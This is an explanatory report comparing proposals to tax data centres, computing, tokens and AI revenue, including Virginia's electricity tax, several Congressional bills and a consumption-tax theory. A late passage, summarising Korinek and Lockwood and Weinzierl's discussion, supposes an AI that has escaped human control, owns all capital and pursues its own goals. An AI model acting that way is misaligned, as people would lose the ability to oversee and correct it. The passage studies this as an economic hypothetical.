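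The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges data centre operators $0.011 for each kilowatt-hour from 1 July 2026 until 1 July 2028. It applies to all data centres above roughly one megawatt, whether or not they run AI, but not to facilities that mainly provide internet access or communications. The utility adds the tax to the monthly bill, and whoever is responsible for the account owes it. Operators that generate their own power must report their use and pay the state directly.

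The state's general fund can keep at most $600 million of this revenue a year. Any excess, after administrative costs, goes back to operators the following year in proportion to what they paid, without interest. At the current rate, revenue would reach the cap when data centres use about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, estimated that Virginia's data centres used about 34 billion in 2023. If their use grew 17% a year from then, it would reach the cap in 2026.

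If data centres used 70 billion kilowatt-hours, the state would collect $770 million and return the roughly $170 million above the cap, lowering the effective rate to about 0.86 cents per kilowatt-hour. A new data centre would then add nothing to the general fund, because larger refunds to other operators would offset the tax it paid, while its neighbours would still bear the noise and the strain on the grid. A lower rate without a cap would have been better in this respect, because each new data centre would have added revenue.

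Virginia's new tax can raise up to $600 million a year from the data centre industry, which receives between $1.6 billion and $2 billion in state exemptions. Loudoun County alone expects to collect more than twice as much from data centres as the state can from the new tax. The tax lasts two years, while the exemption runs until 2035, and operators that invest and hire enough can extend it to 2040 or 2050. The budget also requires a legislative subcommittee to study the exemption and other ways to raise money from data centres, and to report by 15 December 2026.

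Several European governments have removed a tax discount for data centres instead of creating a new tax. Sweden and Norway have stopped charging them a reduced rate of electricity tax, and Finland was due to move them to the general rate in July 2026, according to the Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators.

### Proposals in Congress

Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, has the broadest plan. In August 2026 his staff published a white paper, *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, which calls for a gross receipts tax at "a low single-digit rate" on companies that operate data centres in the United States. A 2% tax on Amazon's and Google's combined cloud sales would raise about $6 billion a year if sales continued at their third-quarter pace. That estimate includes sales from foreign data centres, which the tax might not cover, and leaves out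 Microsoft's cloud sales and the computing that companies do for themselves.

The white paper handles in-house computing by setting a minimum for taxable receipts. The minimum is the data centre's yearly expenses, such as rent, wages and electricity, plus part of the cost of its buildings and equipment, with a profit markup on the total. In the illustrative data centre above, suppose these costs come to $750 million a year and the markup is 20%. The minimum is then $900 million, and a 2% tax raises at least $18 million, even if the owner charges its own AI division only $300 million for the computing. If the data centre earns $1.2 billion from outside customers, the owner owes $24 million. The minimum would apply to the biggest operators, such as those with more than $25 billion of data centre assets, and to data centres that mainly serve very large buyers of computing. It prevents owners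 from avoiding tax by undercharging their own divisions, but an operator would also owe tax on a half-empty data centre, because most of its costs would continue.

Wyden's staff would exempt companies' ordinary IT departments and small local operators that don't sell to the cloud giants. All but the largest operators would also get relief for assets from before 2024. If a fifth of a data centre's assets by cost were that old, its tax would fall by a fifth. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that supports the plan, warned Wyden that companies might expand old sites to exploit this relief, and urged him to add a tax on energy use.

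Wyden would also remove existing tax breaks from new data centres. These include Opportunity Zones, which reward investment in poor areas, and bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year it buys it. In October, he released draft legislation that would end research and development credits for data centres too, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).

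Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, has a much simpler bill. Her *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by any data centre above one megawatt. Salinas projects that the tax would raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. That implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours, which is what Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated American data centres used in 2023, so the projection looks too low. Public Citizen cites estimates that demand could double or triple by 2028, which would raise $3.5 billion to $5.3 billion a year if the tax did little to discourage use.

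The bill divides the money equally among five federal funds, which cover conservation, housing, hazardous waste, highways and energy technology. None of these directly lowers the electricity bills of people who live near data centres. Public Citizen's version of an energy tax would do more for these residents. It would cut an operator's tax if the operator lowered residential rates by at least 1%, and would spend some of the revenue on rate reductions for poorer households.

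Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts proposed another energy tax in a *Time* article in May 2026. Particle.news' *Warren Proposes Energy Tax on Data Centers to Fund Worker Protections* reports that she would scale it so that the largest operators pay the most. The scale would have to depend on an operator's total use across all its sites, or companies could build several smaller data centres to stay in the lower bands. Warren compares one AI data centre's electricity use to that of 100,000 households, or about 120 megawatts. At Virginia's rate, a data centre of that size would pay about $11.5 million a year.

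Senator Mark Warner of Virginia's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* would tax data centres indirectly. It would deny bonus depreciation to any data centre that contains at least one graphics processor and devotes at least 20% of the facility to AI. With bonus depreciation, a company that buys $3 billion of equipment and pays the 21% federal corporate tax saves $630 million immediately. Deducting the cost in five equal yearly parts would save the same total, but those savings would be worth about $543 million today at an 8% discount rate. Losing bonus depreciation would therefore cost the company $87 million, or about 3% of the purchase. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, estimate that the bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. They oppose it as complex and argue for taxing profits instead,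 but find that it would reduce long-run growth by less than 0.05%.

Warner's bill has two weak points. It does not specify whether the 20% refers to floor space, power or computing time. It also spares any data centre with a gold or platinum rating under LEED, a green building standard. The rating applies to the building, but would protect the deduction on all the chips inside, which cost several times as much as the building. A company already planning an efficient building could keep the whole tax break by paying only for certification.

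The bill's disclosure rules might matter more. Operators of data centres that draw 25 megawatts or more would have to file annual reports of their monthly water and electricity use, along with any power they generate themselves. Confidentiality agreements could not prevent this reporting, and knowing violations would carry penalties of up to $100,000 a day. Administering a federal electricity tax would require much of the same information.

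### Taxing the computing itself

Andrew Yang, the entrepreneur who ran for president in 2020, and Simon Johnson, an economist at MIT, have backed a "compute tax". The term has no fixed meaning. Albrecht lists GPU-hours, processing power and data centre electricity as possible bases, while the Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* predicts that governments would count tokens. In the narrowest sense, a compute tax is a tax on the amount of computing a data centre performs.

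The simplest unit to tax is the chip-hour, which cloud providers already use in their bills. But a new chip can do several times as much work in an hour as an old one, so a tax per chip-hour would be lightest, for a given amount of work, on whoever owns the newest hardware. A tax per operation would avoid this, but operations are harder to count. Chips seldom run at their rated speed, because they wait for data from memory. Operations also differ in the effort they take, with those on short numbers needing less than those on long ones. A tax authority would depend on the operator's own logs.

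The larger problem is that a tax per operation would grow heavier as computing got cheaper, as would a chip tax per unit of performance. If new chips in the illustrative data centre did three times as much work, the tax would rise from $26 million to $79 million, even if revenue stayed at $1.2 billion. Better software would have the opposite effect, because a program that reached the same answer in half the steps would halve the tax, even though the answer was worth just as much to the customer.

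Defenders can reply that a government can at least observe an electricity bill. Virginia's experience supports this. Its tax took effect nine days after the legislature passed it, and the first payment was due in September. The law did not need to define AI or count operations, since utilities could add a line to their invoices. When chips improve, the tax on a data centre with a constant electrical load stays the same.

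But this stability is a weakness if the aim is to share in the gains from AI. An electricity tax would collect no more if the services that a data centre runs became ten times as valuable, and a government could not raise the rate very far to make up the difference. Raising $30 billion a year from the 176 billion kilowatt-hours that data centres used in 2023 would take a tax of 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, about twice what American industry pays for the power itself. An electricity tax is suited to charging for local costs and raising modest revenue.

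The think tank ITIF doubts that governments need a new tax base. In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, it calculates that labour's share of national income would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue shrank, whereas it has fallen by about 0.1 points a year over the past 73 years. The calculation is a good reason not to rush, but it assumes that AI will change the economy about as slowly as earlier technologies did, which supporters of a compute tax doubt. It also has no bearing on whether data centres should pay for the costs they impose on neighbours.

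Some opponents want states to ban such taxes in advance. A model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts bills for conservative state legislators, would forbid any tax specifically on the computing power used for AI, according to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing Bias*. An electricity tax like Virginia's might still be allowed, because it applies to every large data centre, whatever its computers do.

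### Taxes on cloud services

Chicago and Maryland already tax cloud computing, and they collect from customers. Chicago applies its long-standing tax on equipment leases, treating the use of someone else's computer over the internet as a lease. The rate rose from 9% to 11% in January 2025 and to 15% in January 2026. Maryland has charged 3% on data processing, hosting and other IT services since July 2025. A business that spends $60,000 a year on cloud computing, all of it used locally, owes $9,000 in Chicago and $1,800 in Maryland.

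Both are destination taxes, so it makes no difference whether the data centre is in Virginia or Oregon. Both cover ordinary services such as data storage as well as AI. They mostly fall on business use.

Cloud taxes like Chicago's also miss much of the computing behind AI. A model company in San Francisco that rents chips in Virginia to train a model owes Chicago nothing for them. Its Chicago customers probably owe the city's lease tax when they use the finished chatbot to process their own data. The lease tax therefore works mainly as a tax on the sale of the finished AI service.

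## The case for taxing tokens or model revenue

A government can tax sales of AI services instead of data centres. Model companies already measure how much each business customer uses and bill for it, usually by the token. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, argues in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026) that this makes a token tax practical. The tax would raise more as companies used more AI, and it would bring in money before the sellers made a profit. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable.

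Supporters also want to make up for lost payroll tax. Ramzanali says about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour. An employer that replaces a worker with software stops paying payroll tax on that worker's wages, which Casar calls "functionally a tax break". Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, wants a consumption tax on AI tokens and robots for the same reason, according to OnLabor, a blog about labour law. OnLabor adds that companies can deduct AI spending as a business expense. But they can deduct wages too, so the relevant difference is payroll tax.

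Suppose an American employer pays a worker $60,000 plus 7.65% in payroll tax, for a total of $64,590. If a firm offers AI software that does the same work for $62,000, the employer buys the software, although the worker would have been cheaper without payroll tax. If the government also taxed AI at 7.65% and the seller passed the tax on, the software would cost $66,743 and the worker would keep the job.

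The argument is weaker when AI is much cheaper than the worker. If the software costs $20,000, a 7.65% tax won't change the employer's decision. It raises $1,530, a third of the payroll tax the employer used to pay, and the government also loses the worker's own payroll and income taxes. Corporate tax on the employer's higher profit would make up some of the loss.

### Amodei, Weinberg, Cuban and Gates

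Amodei suggested a tax on model revenue in an interview with Axios in 2025. The government would take 3% of the revenue from model use and redistribute it "in some way". *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that he called this a "reasonable solution to the problem", though he said it was not in his economic interest. A 3% tax on all of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have come to about $509 million. If the company had been unable to raise its prices, its operating loss would have nearly doubled, from $567 million to about $1.1 billion.

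In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposes a 10% surcharge on token charges, a rate he chose to roughly match what employers pay in payroll tax. DuckDuckGo buys AI for its own products, and he says it would be willing to pay the surcharge. Other proposals specify how to spend the money, but Weinberg thinks nobody knows yet which industries AI will hit hardest, so he would put the revenue in a "lockbox" that Congress could open only to support displaced workers. But government trust funds usually hold Treasury bonds, so the money would probably finance other spending until the payouts began. The government would then have to tax or borrow to pay it back.

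The investor Mark Cuban prefers a fixed tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens on commercial AI providers, Digital Today reported in May 2026. He would exempt open-source models and anything people run on their own devices.

Gates's version is broader than the others because it includes robots, which may do physical work without any tokens being sold. Taxing robots would require either a levy on the machine itself or a way to price its work.

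The size of a fixed tax per token is easy to misjudge. Mallory McMorrow, while running for the Senate in Michigan, proposed a "modest fee" on companies' AI use. The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026) describes it as a fraction of a cent per token. Even a hundredth of a cent per token comes to $100 per million tokens, which is a 1,000% tax if a million tokens sell for $10.

### The Casar bill

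Casar introduced the most developed proposal in Congress, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), or H.R. 10044, on 6 August 2026. It initially had two Democratic co-sponsors, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, and went to the House's education and tax committees.

The bill would tax firms that develop large AI models, modify them or sell access to them. According to PRIA, a service that summarises legislation, each firm would pay the larger of two amounts every year. One is 2% of the fair market value of the tokens its models process. The other is 3% of what customers pay it for AI services, plus certain dealings with related companies. The tax would start a year after the bill became law.

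In a *New York Times* interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, Casar says that taxing the higher of the two amounts stops companies from "rapidly changing the definition of a token". But if the first amount depends on the tokens' value, redefining them wouldn't reduce it anyway, because a company that packs twice as much text into each token has half as many tokens, each worth twice as much.

The rule does more to tax free use. Suppose a company sells $100 of tokens and gives away tokens that would have sold for $80. The revenue calculation gives a tax of $3, but the company owes $3.60 because the token calculation gives 2% of $180. At these rates, the token calculation gives the higher tax once free tokens are worth more than half of paid sales. It would also catch a company that sold tokens to a favoured customer far below the usual price. The tax authority would have to decide the fair value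 of tokens that nobody bought, including tokens from models that a company uses only internally.

Both rates would rise with unemployment. They start at 2% and 3% when unemployment is 5% or lower on the U-4 measure, an official rate that includes people who have given up looking for work. The increases would bring in more money when more people need jobs. But unemployment also rises for reasons unrelated to AI, and a banking crisis would increase the tax just as the companies' customers were cutting back. AI could also do a lot of harm without raising U-4, if displaced workers took worse jobs. The bill would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year to study effects such as lower pay and shorter hours, but the tax rates would not depend on them.

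PRIA's summary lists exclusions for some research and nonprofit uses. The Treasury could also suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

Open-weight models need a separate rule because the developer often earns nothing when someone uses them. The bill would tax the company that deploys the model, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). That condition would be hard to enforce. A hospital that runs an open-weight model to write up doctors' notes might lay nobody off but hire fewer clerks over the next three years, and an auditor would have to work out how many it would otherwise have hired. A hospital that bought the same service from OpenAI could face a higher price regardless of how many clerks it hired. Companies would therefore have a reason to run open-weight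 models themselves.

All the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would pay states, cities, schools, nonprofits and others to create jobs in fields such as childcare, housing and infrastructure. Up to 20% of the money each year could go to job training.

### The three-stage audit

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax set as a percentage of the customer's bill. They would charge it only on final use and exempt AI companies below a revenue threshold. The customer's country would collect it, so countries without model companies would also get revenue. Irwin, Wu and Barez expect AI companies to under-report, and they would make the cloud providers that run the companies' models responsible for checking.

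The cloud provider would start with a black-box audit, which doesn't look inside the model. The provider would record how many tokens each model processed, without exposing what customers wrote, and the tax authority would compare that record with the AI company's tax return. Cloud providers already record how much computing each customer uses and whether it is for training or inference, but counting tokens would be a new duty.

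If the cloud provider could not verify the token count, it would apply a norm, a standard amount based on experience. Norway similarly taxes oil companies on official "norm prices" for their crude, so that they can't cut their tax by reporting a low sale price. For AI, an independent commission would publish the average number of tokens each type of model uses to answer a request, with separate figures for different languages. A company that reported suspiciously few tokens would pay tax on the average. The auditor would still have to know which model had answered, because a company could claim to have used one with a lower norm.

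If the norm failed too, the AI company would have to let outside auditors see how its model generates text. Irwin and colleagues treat this white-box audit as a last resort because it exposes trade secrets. They also concede that nobody has yet made the first two stages work reliably, so a token tax introduced today would depend on white-box audits.

The hardest tokens to check are those a model generates while working out an answer, because the customer never sees them. A company could also split the same text into tokens in several valid ways and report the lowest count. The researchers suggest hidden watermarks in the text, or processors with a sealed area that can confirm what ran on them. Companies that run models on their own hardware would escape the cloud provider's checks, so governments would need a register of advanced chips to find them.

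The plan would put a heavy burden on cloud providers, which would have to log and check usage, calculate the tax and report it to the government. A provider that only rents out machines can measure how heavily they are used but usually can't see the tokens, so it would need access to its customers' software. The provider might also have an interest in the result. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, and Google runs its own models in its own data centres. Irwin and colleagues would impose the same duties on a company that plays both roles, so Google would audit itself.

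Much of this machinery is unnecessary for a percentage tax. If the tax is 10% of the bill, the government needs to know the amount billed, and tax authorities already check sales against bank records and customers' accounts. An independent token count helps only when the bill doesn't show the value of what the customer received, as with free use or AI sold as part of another product.

### What falling prices do to a fixed tax

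If a million tokens sell for $10, a tax of 10 cents per million tokens is 1% of the price. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year. At that pace, the same million tokens would cost 77 cents after one year and 6 cents after two, so the tax would rise to 13% and then 169% of the price. A tax set at 1% of revenue would stay at 1% of the price.

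The table applies this to a customer who spends $100 on AI before tax each year and uses more tokens as they get cheaper.

| Tax | Owed on $100 of tokens today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 3% of revenue | $3 | $3 | $3 |
| Weinberg, 10% of token charges | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| 10 cents per million tokens | $1 | $13 | $169 |
| Cuban, at 50 cents per million tokens | $5 | $65 | $845 |

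These figures overstate the problem for customers who keep moving to the newest models, because the price of the best model falls more slowly than the price of matching last year's best. But they also show that a fixed tax per token is heaviest, relative to price, on cheap models. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens equals 2% of the price of a model that costs $25 per million and 100% of the price of one that costs 50 cents.

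Supporters of a fixed tax have one good reply, which is that a percentage tax raises less as tokens get cheaper, even though the worker replaced by the software doesn't get the job back. Suppose the work takes a billion tokens a year, which cost $10,000 today, and prices fall 13-fold each year. A 3% tax raises $300 this year, $23 next year and less than $2 the year after, whereas a tax of 10 cents per million tokens raises $100 every year. By the third year, that $100 is 169% of what the tokens cost, but it is still little to an employer that no longer pays $64,590 for the worker.

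The tax would do its damage by discouraging uses worth only a little more than their tokens cost. The AI Daily Brief summarises an objection by the economist David Friedman, that a million tokens might produce either spam or valuable legal analysis. A fixed tax charges both the same amount. A law firm would hardly notice it, but a free translation service might close. The $100 would also replace little of the $4,590 in payroll tax. To replace all of it from a billion tokens, the tax would have to be $4.59 per million, nearly half the price today and about six times the price in a year.

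A legislature could lower the fixed amount as prices fell. Doing so every month would make the tax close to a percentage tax, but would also require calculating an average price for thousands of different models.

### How much a revenue tax would raise

OpenAI and Anthropic together take in a little over $100 billion a year. A 3% tax on $100 billion would raise $3 billion, about as much as the federal government, which takes in more than $5 trillion a year from all sources, collects in five hours. At $100,000 a job, including benefits and running costs, $3 billion would pay for 30,000 of the jobs that Casar wants to create. The $100 billion includes sales to foreign customers, which a tax on American use would miss, but leaves out the AI revenue of Google and other companies.

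The Congressional Budget Office expects payroll taxes to raise $1.8 trillion. Replacing a tenth of that with a 3% tax on model revenue would require $6 trillion of revenue, about a fifth of current American GDP. At Weinberg's 10% rate, it would require $1.8 trillion of revenue.

The tax base is growing fast. OpenAI's quarterly revenue rose from $5.7 billion to $10 billion between the first and third quarters of 2026. If model revenue doubled every year, a 3% tax would raise nearly $100 billion in the fifth year.

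Lee Lockwood, Korinek's co-author, is open to a token tax, according to Bloomberg Government. But Leddy reports that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution warn that a tax on AI would slow its adoption and might still not raise enough to address the national debt. They are probably right about the next few years. The best reason to legislate early is that companies could build the tax into their billing systems while the sums are small, and Congress could raise the rate later. Casar says he would rather have the system ready even if the jobs crisis never comes. Irwin and colleagues similarly suggest delaying the tax until AI companies' profits pass a threshold.

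### Redefined tokens, bundles and free use

Each company defines its own tokens. A text in Mandarin takes two to three times as many tokens as the same text in English, and some less common languages take ten to fifteen times as many, according to The AI Daily Brief's summary of Friedman's objections. A fixed tax per token would therefore charge some people more because of the language they speak. A company could also redesign its software so that each token held twice as much text, and then double the price per token. Customers would pay the same as before, but the tax collected would halve.

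Legislators could write their own definition instead. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would tax "computational processing" in units of 10 kilobytes of data, according to Leahey (2026), who finds the choice odd. If the units measure the data a customer sends, a three-megabyte photograph counts as 300 units and the full text of a 500-page novel as about 100, although the photograph may take much less computation to process.

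A tax on revenue avoids the problem of definition, but it requires a price for the AI, and there may not be one when companies sell AI as part of a larger product. Suppose a software company charges $22 a month for its office programs and $30 with an AI assistant. The AI is evidently worth $8, and a 3% tax on it is 24 cents. If the company stops selling the $22 version, it can claim that the assistant accounts for only $1 of the price, and the tax falls to 3 cents. A tax authority could tax the whole $30, or divide the price according to what each part costs to provide. The first method overtaxes the office programs, and the second relies on the company's own accounts.

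Some AI companies charge by the token, some sell credits, and some charge a flat fee for unlimited use. A TaxProf Blog article on state sales taxes recommends that tax authorities start with what the customer has a right to receive, whatever the seller calls it. That is a sensible way to decide whether a sale is taxable, but it doesn't show how to divide the price of a bundle among its parts.

When people use AI for free, there is no sale to tax. A chatbot funded by advertising has revenue, but a tax on "AI services" might not cover it. A search engine that adds AI answers to its results may earn no separate revenue from them. A fixed tax per token would cover this use whether or not anyone pays for the tokens. If 500 million people each used a million free tokens a month, a tax of 10 cents per million tokens would total $600 million a year. The company would have to get that money from paying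 customers or investors, or limit free use. Casar's fair-value rule is a reasonable compromise because the tax on free tokens would fall along with their market price.

A revenue tax can also apply twice to the same AI. Suppose a software company buys $60 of tokens from a model company, adapts the model and sells the finished service for $100. If both companies owe 3%, the government collects $4.80. If the model company sells the same service directly for $100, the government collects $3. To avoid this, the government would have to credit the tax paid at the earlier stage or tax only the final sale. Korinek and Lockwood, like Irwin and colleagues, favour taxing tokens only when they go to final users.

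### Digital services taxes

Several countries already charge technology companies digital services taxes. They introduced these taxes because an ordinary corporate tax generally applies to a foreign company only if it has a physical presence in the country, which search engines and social networks don't need. *Taxing Cross-Border Services* (Hebous, Crowley and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, gives the example of a business in country A that buys an advertisement from a platform in country B, which shows it to people in country C. With a digital services tax, country C can tax the platform's revenue from that advertisement, even though neither company is there.

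Digital services taxes are narrow. Britain's 2% tax covers revenue from search engines, social media and online marketplaces, and applies only to groups with at least £500 million of such revenue worldwide and more than £25 million from British users. Eighteen groups paid it in 2020–21, and five of them paid about 90% of the total. Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Austria together collected about $3.6 billion in 2025, according to *Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026) by CCIA, a technology industry association that opposes these taxes. Amodei's 3% tax would raise about as much from OpenAI and Anthropic today.

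None of these five countries' taxes explicitly covers AI model sales. CCIA describes the French, Italian and Spanish taxes as covering advertising, digital interfaces and either user data or data transfer. Austria taxes only online advertising. A company that sold advertisements in its chatbot might therefore owe tax in these four countries if its revenue was large enough. The British tax already covers AI answers in a search engine because it applies to the search engine's revenue. But the five taxes probably don't cover a £20 monthly chatbot subscription or a company's bill for tokens. Türkiye's tax is the most likely to cover AI subscriptions because it also applies to digital content, according to VATCalc.

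Governments already collect value-added tax on AI sales, though this differs from a tax on tokens or model revenue. OpenAI registered to pay it on ChatGPT in Kazakhstan, according to VATupdate's *ChatGPT to Pay VAT in Kazakhstan Starting May 2025* (2025). In April 2026, Indonesia removed OpenAI from its list of foreign companies that collect the tax and added the AI search company Perplexity, according to VietnamPlus' *Indonesia removes OpenAI from VAT collection list for digital services* (2026). These cases suggest a small market can get an American AI company to register for a tax on its sales there.

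Extending digital services taxes to AI would be simple to draft. France or Britain could add "access to AI models" to the list of taxable services and keep the existing thresholds and rules about where users are. But the new tax would have the same defects as the current one, applying to loss-making companies and to business purchases, with no credit for tax paid earlier in the chain. Hebous and colleagues also report evidence that companies pass digital services taxes on to customers.

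The bigger obstacle is the United States, which regards digital services taxes as discrimination against its companies. About half of Europe's OECD members have announced, proposed or adopted one, according to the Tax Foundation (2026), an American think tank. American officials have threatened tariffs in response, and have negotiated trade deals in which partner countries promise not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies. India abolished its two similar taxes, the second in April 2025.

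Pillar One, part of an international agreement, was supposed to settle the dispute. Countries would have dropped their digital services taxes in return for the right to tax some of the profits of the largest multinationals. The deal would have covered fewer than 100 companies and less than 2% of global profits. Negotiations have stalled, so a country that taxed AI sales now would not have the protection of such an agreement. Most of the leading model companies are American, so a tax with a high revenue threshold would appear to single them out.

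Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act together, and point out that the European Union passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. Those laws did not need the agreement of every member state, but EU taxes generally do, so a single government that feared tariffs on its cars or wine could block the plan.

Another route is Article 12B of the United Nations' model tax treaty, which lets a country tax payments its residents make for automated digital services, probably including chatbot subscriptions. The recommended rate is 3% to 4% of the payment, and a company with low profits can choose to pay tax on its net income instead. The article applies only between countries that include it in their treaty with each other, so a government could not use it to tax American model companies without American consent.

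## The case for taxing only what final users buy

Taxes on chips, data centres and model revenue raise costs for businesses that use AI to make something else. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, argue that governments should avoid raising these costs as long as people remain the main consumers of what the economy produces. A *New York Times* column excerpted on TaxProf Blog explains that, in Lockwood's view, somebody who uses ChatGPT to write a love letter would pay a token tax, but somebody who uses it to build an advertising campaign would not.

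Korinek and Lockwood are both economists at the University of Virginia. Korinek also has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) discloses this and states that the company had no input into the analysis.

### Why economists spare business inputs

Suppose a law firm can draft a contract equally well with $100 of AI or $105 of a clerk's time. A 10% tax on AI raises its cost to $110, so the firm uses the clerk. The contract now costs $5 more to produce, and the government collects nothing. If the government taxes the finished contract instead, the firm still chooses AI, because the tax is the same whichever method it uses.

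In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved a general version of this result, which economists call production efficiency. A government that can tax final goods freely should leave firms' purchases from one another untaxed, because taxing final goods can raise the same money without making production more wasteful.

The example depends on whether the clerk finds other work. If other employers would also pay $105 for the clerk's time, the AI frees up work worth $105 at a cost of $100. If the clerk finds no other job, the economy has spent $100 on AI to replace work that was available anyway. The argument is strongest when displaced workers quickly find new jobs, which supporters of AI taxes doubt will happen.

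Korinek and Lockwood accept some long-standing exceptions. Governments can tax activities that harm other people, and they can tax economic rent, such as a chipmaker's monopoly profits.

### A tax on wages and existing wealth

They favour a broad tax on consumption for this period. They show that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on the wealth people already have.

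Under a consumption tax that adds 25% to prices, someone who earns $100 and spends it all gets $80 of goods and pays $20 of tax, just as if the government had taken 20% of the wage. Someone who spends $100 of old savings also loses 20%. In general, a consumption tax at rate *t* matches a tax of *t*/(1 + *t*) on wages and existing wealth.

A consumption tax doesn't discourage saving. If a worker saves $100 for a year at 5% interest, it grows to $105 and buys $84 of goods, which is 5% more than the $80 it would have bought at the start. A 20% tax on interest would cut that return to 4%. However, a sudden rise in consumption tax is hard on retired people, who may have already paid income tax on the money they saved.

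This matters more as wages shrink as a share of the economy. If labour receives a share *s* of output, a government can collect at most *s*/(1 + *εs*) of output by taxing labour income, where *ε* measures how much people cut their work when the tax rises. With *ε* at an illustrative 0.5, the limit is 50% of output when labour's share is two-thirds, and under 10% when its share is a tenth. Output might grow enough to make the smaller percentage worth more in dollars, but there would also be far more inequality to correct. A consumption tax would still collect from people who live on profits when they spend them.

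Korinek and Lockwood would apply this tax to chatbots, robot cleaners and other AI services at the point of sale, and leave computing equipment and robots untaxed. They would allow some tax on the normal return to capital if evasion or other practical problems keep consumption taxes too low.

None of this yet justifies a special rate for AI. The standard advice today is to tax most goods equally and to redistribute through taxes on earnings, so a chatbot subscription should have the same tax rate as a cinema ticket. Korinek and Lockwood think it may become worthwhile to tax goods at different rates once taxes on earnings matter less. They suggest, for instance, taxing easily monitored digital services more heavily than goods that people can sell on the black market.

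But their theory also gives a reason to tax some AI lightly. A consumption tax raises the price of a dishwasher but doesn't tax the time people spend washing up by hand, so it pushes people towards doing things themselves. To offset this, Korinek and Lockwood would put lower rates on goods that save time than on goods used in activities that take a lot of time. A chatbot that plans a holiday can save its user an evening's work, so the same argument applies to it.

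### When AI does the consuming

In the second stage that Korinek and Lockwood consider, AI systems produce most of the economy's output and use a growing share of it for their own purposes, such as building more data centres. The effect would be similar if a few people owned the AI industry, already had everything they wanted and reinvested the rest. In either case, a consumption tax would raise little revenue. Governments would have to tax AI capital directly, and the taxes on computing power and robots that Korinek and Lockwood advise against today would become central.

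In Korinek and Lockwood's model of this stage, a single AI entity owns all the capital. Every year it spends a fixed share of its resources on its own goals. This spending does not benefit people, and the government cannot tax it. The government takes a constant percentage of the remaining resources and gives it to people to consume, and the AI reinvests the rest. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more now leaves a smaller tree in every later year.

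The best tax rate in the model equals the rate at which people discount the future, meaning how much less they value consumption a year later. Economists commonly put this discount rate at around 4%, so the best tax rate is also about 4%, regardless of the AI's productivity or goals. More patient people would choose a lower tax rate and let the capital grow faster.

The 4% rate applies to the whole stock of capital, not only to the year's profit. If $100 of capital grows to $120 after the AI's own spending, the tax takes $4.80, or 24% of the growth.

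The result relies on the assumption that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's well-being. Korinek and Lockwood also consider people who are less willing to wait for consumption, even when the rewards are large. With the same 4% discount rate and 20% growth, the optimal tax is then about 11%, which takes nearly two-thirds of the growth. The model also assumes that the AI spends the same share on its own goals whatever the tax rate. A real owner, human or not, might respond to the tax by hiding capital or spending more on things the government couldn't tax.

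Matthew Weinzierl, a Harvard Business School economist who was the discussant of an earlier draft, asks in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025) why an AI that had escaped human control would let people tax it. This is a serious problem for the result, which requires an AI that is independent enough to own everything but still pays its taxes. If people were still in charge, Weinzierl argues, taxing capital would not be a radical step. Most countries already tax dividends, interest and corporate profits, partly because this helps citizens see the economic system as legitimate, and losing some investment would matter little in a very rich economy.

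### How value-added tax spares businesses

Most countries already have a tax designed to fall on final use, the value-added tax (VAT). A registered business charges VAT on its sales, subtracts the VAT shown on the invoices for its purchases, and sends the government the difference. This subtraction removes the tax from business inputs.

Foreign sellers need extra rules because AI services don't pass through customs. A country first has to treat a service as sold where the customer is. Hebous and colleagues point out that some countries tax services based only on where the seller performs the work, which can leave foreign digital services untaxed. More than 60 countries make foreign sellers of online services register and collect the tax on sales to households. For sales to businesses, governments generally use the reverse charge, in which the buyer reports the tax and deducts it if entitled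 to a credit.

The table shows a $20 monthly subscription in a country with 20% VAT, assuming the seller adds the whole tax to its price.

| Buyer | Monthly bill from the seller | What the buyer does | Cost over a year | Tax the government keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | $24 | Pays it | $288 | $48 |
| Registered firm, ordinary plan | $24 | Reclaims $4 | $240 | $0 |
| Registered firm, reverse charge | $20 | Reports $4 and deducts $4 | $240 | $0 |
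| School exempt from VAT, ordinary plan | $24 | Cannot reclaim | $288 | $48 |

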